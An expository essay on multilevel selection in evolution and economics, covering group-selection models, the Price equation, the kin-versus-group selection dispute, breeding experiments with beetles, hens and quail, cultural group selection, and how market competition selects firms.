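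Altruism can keep spreading if something renews the differences between groups. If everyone leaves their group after each generation and forms new groups with an assortment of 0.36, altruists reach 90% after about 35 generations and continue towards 100%.

Forming new groups is not enough to sustain altruism without assortment. If individuals join groups of 100 at random, the between-group share of the variance is only about 0.01. Altruists then fall from 50% to 48% in the first generation and keep falling. An altruist in a group of 100 also gets back only 0.05 units of the 5 units of benefit it creates, which is less than it gives up by helping.

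One way to renew the differences between groups is to start each group from very few founders. Most animals start life as a single cell, so a mutant cell that multiplies at the body's expense does not automatically get into the next body. *Multilevel selection favors fragmentation modes that maintain cooperative interactions in multispecies communities* (Henriques, van Vliet and Doebeli, 2021) describes a drawback for microbial communities that depend on several species. A small founding group tends to exclude cheats, but it may also lack a species that the community needs.

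### Many small groups or a few large ones

In 2006 the theoretical biologists Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak worked out how the size and number of groups affect altruism. In their model, a population has *m* groups, each with room for *n* members. One individual at a time reproduces, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring usually joins the same group. An altruist gives up *c* of its own payoff to provide a benefit *b*, which the other members of its group share. When a group outgrows its limit, it splits in two with a small probability *q* and otherwise loses a random member. Each split eliminates another group at random, so the number of groups stays constant.

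Traulsen and Nowak then asked whether a single altruist in a selfish population has a better chance of taking over than a mutant with no effect on fitness. If selection is weak and groups rarely split, the takeover has two stages.

First, the altruist's descendants have to take over their own group. They are at a disadvantage because they lose *c* by helping and because an altruist receives no help from itself. The combined disadvantage is proportional to *c*(*n* − 1) + *b*, so it increases with group size.

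Then the altruistic group's descendants have to replace the other groups. Members of a fully altruistic group are each *b* − *c* better off than members of a selfish one, so their group reaches its limit sooner and splits more often. This advantage is proportional to (*m* − 1)(*b* − *c*), so it increases with the number of groups, *m*.

Altruism is favoured if the advantage is larger than the handicap. Rearranging gives

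*b* / *c* > 1 + *n* / (*m* − 2)

With many groups, altruism is favoured when the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds about 1 + *n*/*m*, where *n* is the size of each group and *m* is the number of groups. In a population of 10,000, the benefit has to be about 1.01 times the cost with 1,000 groups of 10, about twice the cost with 100 groups of 100, and more than 25 times the cost with 20 groups of 500. Altruism is never favoured with just two groups.

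Migration makes the condition harder to meet. If each newborn moves to another group with a small probability λ, the requirement for many large groups becomes

*b* / *c* > 1 + *n* / *m* + λ / *q*

The last term is large if individuals move between groups often compared with how often groups split. Selfish migrants can then take over an altruistic group before it has had much chance to multiply.

Nowak presented group selection in this model as a different process from kin selection. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, rederived the result with kin selection methods and disagreed. Because splits and migration are so rare, one lineage takes over each group before the next split or migration, and all the group's members descend from a recent common ancestor. Relatedness in the competition between groups is therefore 1, the highest possible value. Small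 groups do well in this model partly because it assumes extremely strong assortment.

Lehmann and colleagues also built a version in which all adults reproduce at once and then die, so relatedness can be well below 1. The condition had the same form, with 2*n*λ in place of λ/*q*. Both results depend on groups competing with one another for space. If neighbours compete for the same local resources instead, a helper's extra surviving relatives crowd each other out, which can cancel the benefits of helping entirely. In terms of the Price equation, the more helpful groups then no longer grow faster, so there is no between-group selection to offset the loss within groups.

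These results compare only two types. In *Multilevel selection in multitype populations*, de Azevedo-Lopes and Traulsen (2026) simulated 1,000 types with random payoffs in a population of up to 120. Dividing the population into more groups produced more pairs of types in which whichever starts out common tends to win, and fewer pairs that can coexist. The result depended on both group size and total population size.

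### What the Price equation cannot do

The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any two generations, whatever happened between them. Similarly, a company's profit always equals its revenue minus its costs. That formula helps explain last year's profit but cannot be used to predict next year's revenue. In the worked example, the prediction came from the assumptions about costs, benefits and groups, and the equation only divided up the result.

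Critics, including the economist Matthijs van Veelen, have compared the equation to a footballer's statement that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is useful to a child learning the game. He values the equation as a general definition of selection, which lets researchers check that they are talking about the same thing. His reply defends the equation well as a definition, but it implies that forecasting needs something else.

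A correct calculation for one generation is not enough to calculate the next. *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration* (2011) points out that the equation gives the new overall share of altruists but not how they are spread across groups. In the worked example, the share of altruists could go from 51.7% to 53.3% if the groups stay as they are, or to 49.7% if everyone first moves into random groups of 100.

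The two parts of the equation also need not correspond to separate causes. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another have a trait that raises its bearer's fitness by 1 and has no effect on anyone else. The first group has the higher average fitness, so the equation attributes 36% of the change to between-group selection, even though no individual's fitness depends on its group. An alternative method, contextual analysis, measures how a group's make-up affects an individual whose own trait is held fixed, and in this case the effect is zero. Gardner objects that contextual analysis still treats the individual as the thing under selection, so it does not measure group selection in the traditional sense. It is, however, a more sensible way to tell whether living in a particular group made a difference.

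The philosopher Jonathan Birch makes a similar point about Hamilton's rule in *Are kin and group selection rivals or friends?* The statistical equivalence of kin and group selection does not settle what causes evolutionary change. Two populations could have the same covariance even if one consisted of scattered families and the other of tight, competing groups.

Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, notes that estimating *b* and *c* by fitting a straight line to data always gives values that agree with Hamilton's rule, but predicts nothing new, because the researcher must already know the change in the trait. The values can also be misleading. van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, simulated a trait whose effect on fitness was quadratic, with no linear part. Fitting a straight line gave a linear effect of 0.984, and the Price equation still balanced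 exactly.

Van Veelen's solution is to choose a rule that fits how the trait works. Suppose help succeeds only if both partners cooperate. Each partner then gains 5, but a cooperator loses 1 either way. If pairs form at random, there is no assortment and relatedness is zero, so a rule with a fixed benefit would suggest that cooperation never spreads. But a cooperator's expected gain is 5 times the chance of meeting another cooperator, which exceeds the loss of 1 when cooperators make up more than 20% of the population. Cooperation therefore spreads above that level and declines below it.

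Assortment increases the between-group share of variance, but it can slow the spread of a practice that benefits the group when people do best alongside those who do something different. Beheim and Bell give the example of whale hunting in Lamalera, an Indonesian village, where a crew needs a harpooner, a helmsman and someone to bail out the boat. If harpooners mostly joined other harpooners, the boats would catch fewer whales.

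## The dispute over group selection and what experiments showed

Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that a man ready to die for his comrades would often leave no children, but that a tribe with many such men would defeat most other tribes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the founders of modern evolutionary theory agreed that selection between groups could favour altruism in principle but doubted that it mattered much. Many mid-twentieth-century ecologists were less careful and assumed that animals act for the good of their species.

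### The attack on group selection

The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards turned this assumption into an explicit theory in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962). He proposed that animals limit their breeding so that the population does not exhaust its food. In his view, territories, pecking orders and mass displays show animals how crowded they are, which leads them to breed less when numbers are high. An animal that ignored these signals would leave more young than its neighbours, so the theory depended on selection between groups, in which unrestrained populations starved and died out.

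The biologist John Maynard Smith recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that most of his colleagues "swallowed it whole". The ornithologist David Lack did not, and offered a simpler explanation for small clutches of eggs. Chicks in an oversized brood go hungry, so a bird that lays fewer eggs may raise more survivors and thus benefit from its own restraint.

Maynard Smith tested the logic of group selection in 1964 with a model of mice living in haystacks. One mated female founds each colony, her descendants breed there for several generations, and then all the mice leave, mate at random and start new colonies. A haystack of timid mice sends out more colonists than a haystack of aggressive ones, but aggressive mice take over any haystack that contains both types. Timidity can therefore spread only if enough haystacks contain no aggressive mice. He concluded that group selection can work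 only when members of a group are genetically very similar and groups differ from each other.

Maynard Smith published the term "kin selection" in the same paper. It came out of a discussion in Oxford with Lack and two other biologists, who thought Hamilton's idea was right and wanted a name to distinguish it from Wynne-Edwards's, which they thought was wrong. The two ideas were less distinct than the names suggest, since the colonies in Maynard Smith's own model were families.

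In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), George Williams argued that biologists should explain a trait by the simplest form of selection that suffices, and turn to group selection only when selection among individuals clearly fails to explain it. He pointed out that a herd of deer may be fast only because each deer runs fast to save itself. The herd's speed is then a by-product of selection among individuals, even if fast herds outlast slow ones.

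Williams did accept one case of group selection, which involves a gene variant in mice called the t-allele. *Levels of Selection* (Sinervo, 1997) explains that a male with one copy passes it on in 85–95% of his sperm instead of the usual half, but a male with two copies is sterile. Selection therefore favours the t-allele among the sperm of males with one copy but acts against it among individual males. Lewontin and the geneticist Leslie Dunn argued that selection also acts against it at a third level, among local populations, because a small one dies out if all its males are sterile.

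Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) put the gene at the centre of the theory and treated organisms as vehicles that genes build. On this view, a gene spreads if its effects lead to more copies of it. This explains why relatives help each other and why the t-allele can spread even though it harms its carriers. Dawkins called the main objection to group selection "subversion from within". Even a group made up entirely of altruists will eventually contain a selfish mutant, whose descendants will outbreed the rest. Individuals usually reproduce much faster than groups do, so the selfish line is likely to take over the group before the group has multiplied.

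### The revival

The biologist David Sloan Wilson began to rebuild the theory of group selection in 1975, and he and the philosopher Elliott Sober set out the full case in *Unto Others* (1998). They noted that the gene's-eye view identifies the replicator but not the interactor. Genes can spread because they help a cell, an organism or a group, and we can count the copies in each case.

They also objected to the haystack model's assumption that altruists disappear completely from every mixed group. How fast altruists decline within a group depends on the costs and benefits of altruism. In the earlier example of two groups, the decline was slow enough that the first group's faster growth initially outweighed it.

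Wilson's "trait group" is any set of individuals who affect one another's fitness for some part of their lives, which can be very brief, as when larvae share a fruit and fly off as adults. Wynne-Edwards meant whole populations that persist or go extinct. Much of the later dispute came from using "group selection" for both, since showing that trait groups matter does little to support the claim that birds hold back from breeding to save their population.

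Wynne-Edwards's mechanism is at least possible, however. *The evolution of reproductive restraint through social communication* describes simulations of predators and prey spread out in space. The predators evolved to use a signal of overcrowding and to breed less in response, and variants that ignored the signal did not take over. The simulations do not show that real animals such as grouse or starlings have evolved this restraint.

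### Which disagreements are about facts

Kin selection and the newer form of group selection are mathematically equivalent in most if not all cases, so they often predict exactly the same thing. The sex ratios of some parasitic wasps are a good example. Suppose *n* females lay their eggs in the same place, the young mate there, and only the mated daughters leave. Hamilton worked out in 1967 that, in the simplest version of this case, selection favours a proportion of sons equal to

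(*n* − 1) / 2*n*

With two mothers, a quarter of the young should be male. With ten, 45% should be, and the share approaches half as the number of mothers grows. With one mother, the share is zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise their sisters.

In terms of kin selection, a mother gains little from extra sons because they compete with their brothers for mates. In terms of group selection, a mother who produces more sons than her neighbours does better than they do, but a place with more daughters sends out more mated females. The formula gives the point at which these two effects balance. Counting wasps can test the formula, but it cannot favour one description over the other. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, counts biased sex ratios among the great successes of multilevel explanations, and supporters of kin selection claim the same success.

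In *The Relation between Kin and Multilevel Selection* (2016), the philosopher Samir Okasha uses causal diagrams to argue that two equivalent formulas may still differ in how well they represent causes. A vampire bat that regurgitates blood for a hungry companion affects that companion's fitness directly, and a kin-selection account represents this causal path closely. A multilevel account fits better if each bee's work adds to the size of its colony and only large colonies can divide, because the bee then affects the others' reproduction through a property of the whole colony. An experimenter could investigate whether the effect runs through the group by changing the colony's size while leaving the behaviour of individual bees alone.

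The dispute intensified again in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson published *The Evolution of Eusociality* in *Nature*. Eusocial species, such as ants and honeybees, have workers that mostly do not breed. Biologists usually explained this with inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's own reproduction plus its effects on others' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Nowak and his co-authors argued that inclusive fitness works only under restrictive assumptions and that ordinary models of natural selection make it unnecessary. In their account, eusociality begins when a mutation makes daughters stay at a nest worth defending, and close relatedness results from colony life rather than causing it.

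In a 2011 reply in *Nature*, 137 biologists argued that inclusive fitness is as general as natural selection and has produced many successful predictions, including when insects should bias their sex ratios and when workers should stop each other from laying eggs. The claim about generality holds if researchers fit the costs and benefits to the observed outcome, but Hamilton's rule then predicts nothing new.

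The role of relatedness in the origin of eusociality is a more factual question. One early theory relied on the unusual genetics of ants, bees and wasps, in which full sisters share three quarters of their genes. Sinervo notes that relatedness in many bee colonies is far below three quarters, and that termites and naked mole rats are eusocial without this genetic system. But William Hughes and colleagues (2008) compared mating habits across 267 species of bees, wasps and ants and concluded that the ancestral females in all eight eusocial lineages they examined had mated with only one male. Colonies therefore probably began as close families. Kin selection would predict this, though daughters who stay with a once-mated mother would also be close relatives on Nowak's account.

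Birch and Okasha reviewed the dispute in *BioScience*. According to *Contrasting views of kin selection assessed* (2014), they found that both sides were right about some things and had sometimes talked past each other.

### Selection experiments on beetles and plants

Experiments can at least settle whether groups respond to selection. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade kept colonies of flour beetles, which eat one another's eggs and pupae, and counted the adults every 37 days. In one treatment he founded new colonies from the most populous ones, and in another from the least populous. He also kept colonies without group selection, in which the beetles still competed with one another.

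Wade's *Group Selection among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium* (1976) reported a clear response to group selection within three or four rounds. The selected colonies at times differed from the unselected ones by more than 200%. The colonies without group selection shrank from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds. Selection among the beetles within each colony was evidently reducing its size, and selection between colonies was strong enough to counteract this.

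Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, applied group and individual selection to small cress plants, *Arabidopsis*, in 1985. For group selection, he kept the three out of nine populations with the largest or smallest average leaf area. For individual selection, he bred from the eight plants with the largest or smallest leaves in each population of 16. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that leaf area responded to selection of whole populations but not to selection of individual plants.

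Although each leaf belongs to a single plant, a plant may grow large leaves by shading its neighbours. Choosing the largest plants therefore also chooses those that do most to stunt others, and the next generation consists entirely of such plants. Choosing the leafiest population avoids this problem, because the population's average already includes the harm that plants do to one another.

Goodnight later tested the role of interactions more directly with communities of two beetle species. He selected whole communities for population size or for how many beetles emigrated, and the communities responded. When he separated the species, the differences between the selected lines vanished. Pairing one selected species with an unselected strain of the other brought back the differences in emigration but not in population size. Part of what evolved was a relationship between the two species, which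 selection on individuals in either could not have targeted.

Goodnight's 2005 review listed a dozen laboratory studies of group selection, all of which found a significant response, usually larger than classical models would suggest. He gives two reasons for the difference. The models assumed that traits add up, whereas real groups contain many interactions. Many models also mixed all the survivors together before forming new groups, while Wade started each new colony from a single old one, so differences between colonies could build up over time.

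### Muir's hens

Egg producers in the United States kept hens in shared cages, where the birds often pecked each other to death. Farmers trimmed their beaks to limit the damage. William Muir of Purdue University tried breeding instead. He placed the daughters of each cock together in a nine-bird cage, left their beaks untrimmed, and selected or rejected each family as a unit. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reported these yearly figures:

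| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen placed in the cage | 91 | 237 |

By generation 6, hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens caged alone, whose mortality was 9.1%. Egg output per hen rose by 160%, mostly because the hens lived longer. Days survived doubled, while the daily laying rate rose by less than a third.

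David Sloan Wilson tells a famous, more dramatic version of this experiment in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. In that version, Muir also bred a second line from the most productive hen in each cage, and after a few generations the hens in that line were killing one another. Muir's 1996 summary compares the group-selected hens only with unselected ones, so its figures do not measure the effect of selecting the best individuals. Evidence on that effect comes from a commercial line. The USDA Agricultural Research Service reports that more than 20 years of selecting the line for production raised egg output significantly, while deaths from aggression and cannibalism among birds with untrimmed beaks rose about tenfold.

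Some biologists call Muir's result kin selection because his cages held sisters. Wilson answers that both of Muir's lines lived with sisters, so kinship cannot explain the difference between them, but this argument depends on how the second line was housed. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* describes a later, more informative experiment, in which researchers kept Japanese quail 16 to a cage and selected individual birds for their weight at 43 days. One line was caged with half-siblings and the other with random birds. The response to selection was roughly ten times as large in the family line as in the random line, where it was not significantly different from zero. Fighting and cannibalism killed 6.6% of birds in family cages and 8.5% in random ones.

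In a family cage, an aggressive quail tends to have aggressive relatives as cagemates, which lowers its own weight. Selecting heavy birds therefore also selects peaceful ones. Muir similarly said in ProSocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016) that group selection with randomly formed groups "does not work very well". Selection between groups therefore worked well in his hens because the groupmates were related, and the result can be described as both group selection and kin selection.

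He also described a pig-breeding company that had great success with group selection until new owners discarded the animals as "a bunch of pacifists". The cooperative pigs did well when grouped with their own kind, but lost fights when farmers mixed them with pigs from other lines.

These experiments show that groups can have heritable differences on which selection can act. They do not show how often selection among groups in nature is as strict as it was in Muir's experiments, where he prevented migration and bred only from the best cages. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* notes that most biologists consider the ideal conditions for group selection rare. Those conditions are small groups of close relatives, little migration, and failed groups that leave no survivors to breed elsewhere.

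Marín, Clark and colleagues, in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, counted 280 studies that support multilevel selection, 100 of them in the field. To count as support, a study only had to explicitly measure selection at more than one level. They excluded studies that only proposed group selection as a possible explanation, and they acknowledge that journals prefer positive results. The count refutes the claim that nobody has measured multilevel selection, but it gives little evidence of how often selection between groups is stronger than selection within them.

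### Cultural group selection in humans

Muir is wary of applying his results to people because human culture "evolves by learning", as he says in Purdue Alumnus' *Down with the Pecking Order*. But learning may make group selection easier. Cultural group selection is the spread of norms or practices because groups that have them grow, win or are imitated. Peter Richerson and colleagues (2016) argue in *Cultural Group Selection Plays an Essential Role in Explaining Human Cooperation* that it explains why people cooperate in large groups of non-relatives, and why the form and scale of cooperation vary so much between societies.

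Their argument starts from how much groups differ. Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath (2009) compared neighbouring countries and found that differences between them made up about 8% of the variation in answers to a survey of values, but only about 0.5% of genetic variation. Under the condition for altruism to spread in groups, a practice would need a benefit about 12 times its cost if 8% of variation were between groups, and 200 times its cost if only 0.5% were. The survey may overstate cultural variation, since neighbouring countries also differ in wealth and laws, which affect people's answers.

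Migration reduces genetic differences between groups, but it need not reduce cultural ones if newcomers adopt local norms. Groups can also spread their practices without killing anyone, by attracting migrants or imitators. Conquest spreads practices more slowly. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Richerson (1995) used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate that between 2% and 31% of local groups broke up each generation, depending on the region. They calculated that a beneficial practice would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread at such rates, which is too slow to explain rapid social change.

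The psychologist Steven Pinker rejected most of this reasoning in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012). He objects that societies do not make copies of themselves as genes do. An empire succeeds by growing large or lasting long, and its leaders design many of its innovations on purpose, so he thinks natural selection adds nothing to ordinary historical explanation. He also doubts that humans evolved to sacrifice themselves for their group. People are more generous when others are watching, and armies have relied heavily on conscription, pay and the punishment of deserters. If helping the group also helps the individual, selection on individuals is enough to explain the behaviour.

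Supporters of cultural group selection usually reply that selection requires neither exact copying nor undesigned variants. On coercion, they point to Boyd and Richerson, who showed in 1992 that punishment can make almost any norm stable, including useless ones, because each person does better by complying. Selection among individuals then favours following whichever norm the group enforces, whether it punishes cowardice or bad table manners, but competition between groups can favour one norm over the other.

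Sarah Mathew and Boyd (2011) found, for example, that the Turkana, herders in Kenya, mount cattle raids with hundreds of men, many of whom are neither relatives nor friends, and that their communities punish cowards and deserters. This version of the theory would therefore predict the coerced soldiers Pinker describes. His objections remain strong against the idea that genetic group selection gave people an instinct for self-sacrifice, but they are weaker against the claim that groups with better-enforced rules have displaced others. Historians and anthropologists can check that claim case by case.

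In the Turkana example, cooperation among raiders harms neighbouring peoples, whose cattle they take. Between-group selection favours whatever helps one group outdo another, which can include hostility to outsiders as well as kindness to members. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007) simulated groups whose members could be altruistic or selfish towards their own group, and tolerant or hostile towards others. Altruism and hostility did poorly separately but could spread together, because hostile altruists started wars and won them. The simulated populations were usually either selfish and peaceful or altruistic and warlike. The simulation cannot show that human evolution went this way, but it does show that selection for cooperation within groups need not make anyone kinder to outsiders.

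### Major transitions

Competition within a group can become so weak that the group turns into an individual. Okasha (2009), in *Units and levels of selection*, defines a major evolutionary transition as a change in which units that once lived and reproduced alone become integrated into a larger whole. For example, genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, says that the parts lose much of their autonomy and come to share a reproductive fate. The parts may be relatives, like the cells of a body, or unrelated partners, like the microbes that merged to form the first complex cells.

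In terms of the Price equation, a transition shrinks the part of the change that comes from selection within groups. One way to do this is to remove variation within the group. An animal that grows from a single fertilised egg has cells with almost identical genes, so a liver cell loses nothing genetically by leaving reproduction to eggs and sperm. Another way is to stop members from profiting at each other's expense. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, but other workers eat nearly all of them, so a worker has little to gain from laying and spreads its genes better by helping the queen. Normal sperm production similarly gives each of a male's two copies of a gene an equal chance of being passed on, although the t-allele is an exception and is passed on more than half the time.

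Such controls can fail, as in cancer, where cells multiply at the body's expense but usually die with it. Rainey describes rarer cancers that survive by spreading from one animal to another, among dogs, Tasmanian devils or shellfish, and now evolve as separate lineages. In experiments with bacteria, by contrast, mutant cells that exploited a simple group became the means by which the group reproduced, much as eggs and sperm do for an animal. Rainey also considers whether people and AI systems could become parts of a new individual.

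Human groups have weaker controls of this kind. Bowles (2006) argued that food sharing and monogamy among early humans reduced differences in reproduction within a group, which put altruists at less of a disadvantage and made between-group selection more effective. But people still have their own children, compete with fellow members and sometimes change groups, so human societies remain far less integrated than a body or a honeybee colony.

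## What competition among firms selects for

Firms are human groups that compete openly, grow at very different rates and often fail, so selection should be easier to observe among them than among tribes or nations. Economists have long used selection to defend the standard assumption that firms maximise profit. If markets remove the firms that make serious mistakes, the survivors may behave much as the equations in economics textbooks predict, even though managers do not solve those equations.

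### Survival of the profitable

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, started from the fact that nobody can choose the most profitable action with certainty when the future is uncertain. Suppose one investment has a higher average return than a safer one but could lose a fortune. Their ranges of possible outcomes overlap, so nobody knows in advance which will earn more. A manager can prefer one range to the other, but the goal of maximising profit doesn't determine which to choose.

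Firms that make money survive and firms that keep losing it disappear, whatever their managers intended. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, even though none of the travellers knows. Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer says this will not affect how many people they hire. Firms that already use less labour now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive, and the average firm in the industry ends up using less labour.

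Alchian argued that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as a race has a winner even if all the runners are loafing. The market can also select only from practices firms have tried, so the best possible practice may never appear.

Luck can also look like skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. Alchian estimated that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if players passed the game on to their heirs, about a dozen after a thousand. We therefore can't infer much about a firm's management from its having lasted a century unless we know how many similar firms started out with it.

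Alchian thought that real managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup or accounting ratio, rather than act at random. An imperfect copy sometimes turns out to be an improvement. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms behave as if they were maximising their expected returns with full knowledge of costs and demand, much as an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had calculated the angles. He reasoned that firms that happen to behave this way prosper and expand while the others run out of resources, so economists could safely go on assuming profit maximisation. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) points out that this goes well beyond Alchian, who expected selection to produce relatively good firms but not necessarily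 optimal ones.

### Winter's objections

Sidney Winter, who later co-developed the theory of routines, examined Friedman's argument in his 1964 doctoral dissertation. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls building simple models of an evolving industry and finding that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Theorists can prove that firms must maximise profit or die, but the proofs need strong assumptions, according to Winter (2008) in *Competition and Selection*.

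One condition for selection is retention, meaning that firms' behaviour must persist. Friedman allowed a firm's behaviour to come from habit, random chance or anything else. But if a firm makes the right decision by chance this year, its growth does not make that decision any more common next year. Nelson and Winter made routines central to their theory because routines persist.

Profitable firms must also expand, and the best practice must stay the best as they do. Collins (2013), in *Nelson and Winter’s An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, summarises how Nelson and Winter's model departs from Friedman's prediction. In the model, firms may never discover the best rule, a poor rule may survive because of the path the industry happened to take, and the best rule may change as the mix of firms changes.

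Blume and Easley (2002) confirmed that the last problem is serious. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, they modelled firms that can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. Under reasonable conditions, only profit maximisers survived. But as firms grew, prices changed, and so did the relative profits of different technologies. The economy could cycle without ever settling into the efficient state that textbooks describe.

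Survival in their model also depends on the owners' patience. Let *β* be the weight an owner gives to next year's consumption compared with this year's, and *R* the return on each pound invested. If one owner's *βR* stays below another's by a constant proportion, the first owner's firm shrinks towards nothing. For example, an owner with *β* = 0.98 who earns 2% has a *βR* of about 1.00, while an owner with *β* = 0.94 who earns 5% has a *βR* of about 0.99. The first owner's firm survives despite being less profitable, because its owner takes less money out.

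Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, argued that it is not obvious what "maximising" means in an evolving economy. For example, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999) showed that the policy that maximises the expected value of a firm's dividends is not the one that gives the firm the best chance of survival. Owners who maximise dividends will limit how much money stays in the firm, and a long enough run of losses can exhaust any limited reserve.

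Suppose a firm has £5 million in reserve and each year has a 60% chance of gaining £1 million and a 40% chance of losing £1 million. If it keeps all its profits, the chance that it ever runs out of money is (0.4/0.6)⁵, or about 13%. If it pays out everything above £5 million, it is certain to run out eventually, after about 74 years on average. Over a few decades, selection might barely favour one policy over the other, but over centuries it would favour firms that hoard cash.

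Outside investors could in principle correct such problems by funding the best firms. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains that this works if investors have accurate expectations and can trade against every risk. Otherwise, over-optimistic investors may keep their wealth and continue to support firms that do not maximise profits.

David Sloan Wilson compared Friedman's argument to some biologists' mistake of assuming that every trait is an adaptation. In *A tale of two classics*, Wilson (2012) writes that we can predict that many desert animals will be sandy-coloured without knowing how their bodies make the pigment. But the prediction works only because we have correctly identified the selection pressure, the need to avoid being seen. Similarly, Friedman's argument works only if profit determines survival and selection has had time to act.

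### How strongly markets select

Inefficient firms are common, which they would not be if selection for efficiency were strong and fast. Chad Syverson reported in *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) that, in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant near the bottom.

In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India. The advice raised productivity by 17% in the first year, so competition had evidently not already forced the firms to adopt the recommended practices. Many owners had not known about them or had doubted that they would be profitable. Better-run rivals had not displaced these firms, partly because owners relied on relatives to manage plants, which limited how far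 a good firm could expand.

Studies that follow firms over time find that productive ones tend to survive and grow, but the link is fairly loose. *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth* (Giovanni Dosi and colleagues, 2015) compared manufacturers in the United States and several European countries. Productivity accounted for only a modest part of the differences in growth between firms, and recent improvements in productivity mattered more than its level.

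Even a steady advantage changes an industry slowly. If firms with a certain practice make up 10% of a market and grow 2% a year faster than the rest, they will take about 111 years to reach half of it. Chance can outweigh an advantage of this size. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Jerker Denrell, Chengwei Liu and Gaël Le Mens in which performance depends on both skill and luck. If luck persists from year to year and is occasionally extreme, the very best performers owe their results more to luck than to skill, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

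Ryan Decker and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that the link between productivity and growth has weakened among American businesses since the 1980s. A business with a given productivity advantage now adds fewer jobs than it would have then. Productivity differences between businesses have grown, so a lack of variation does not explain the weaker link.

Most studies measure productivity by revenue, which mixes efficiency with price. Suppose two bakeries use the same amount of flour and labour. One makes 110 loaves and sells them at £1 each, while the other makes 100 and sells them at £1.20. The second looks more productive because it takes in £120 instead of £110, but it is less efficient.

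Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated the effects of efficiency and demand by studying industries where they could observe both prices and physical quantities. These industries made simple products such as concrete, bread, coffee and cardboard boxes, so units from different plants were comparable. Efficient plants tended to charge less, and plants with high revenue productivity tended to charge more. Both efficiency and strong demand helped a plant survive, but demand mattered more. Markets therefore selected for profitability, and efficiency was only one source of it.

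A firm might face strong demand because of a good location, loyal customers, a better product or few nearby rivals. Society benefits from some of these more than others. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger, 2020) estimated that the average American markup over marginal cost rose from 21% in 1980 to 61%, partly because firms with high markups gained market share. Economists dispute the size and meaning of the increase. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (David Autor and colleagues, 2020) argues that markets have increasingly rewarded the most productive firms, which also tend to have high markups. A firm's growth alone is therefore not enough to tell whether it served customers better or gained the power to charge them more.

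### When the profitable practice is harmful

The economist Andrei Shleifer (2004) asked in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* whether people blame greed for conduct that results from competition. His examples included child labour, bribery and the manipulation of company accounts. A factory that cuts its costs by employing children can lower its prices, and a competitor that employs only adults may have to employ children too or close. Likewise, a firm that bribes customs officers to reduce its duties can undercut an importer that pays in full.

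Shleifer argues that owners may be willing to pay for ethical conduct, but competition leaves them less money to do so. This would explain why competition matters even though a monopolist also saves money by employing children. Suppose a shirt costs £8 to make without child labour and £7 with it. At a price of £10, an owner who refuses to employ children still earns £2 per shirt. If competitors who use child labour push the price down to £7.50, that owner loses 50p per shirt.

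Whether a harmful practice pays depends on customers and the law as well as on costs. It is profitable when

*s* > *qL* + *pF*

where *s* is the money the practice saves, *q* the probability that customers find out, *L* the profit the firm then loses, *p* the probability that the authorities catch it, and *F* the penalty. The harm to outsiders does not appear in the formula. It affects the firm only if customers, courts or regulators turn it into a cost.

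Suppose a factory saves £100,000 a year by dumping waste in a river and does £1 million of damage downstream. Its customers cannot tell how it disposes of waste, so *q* is zero. If it has a 5% chance of being caught and the fine is £500,000, the expected penalty is only £25,000, so dumping is profitable. The fine would have to exceed £2 million to make dumping unprofitable.

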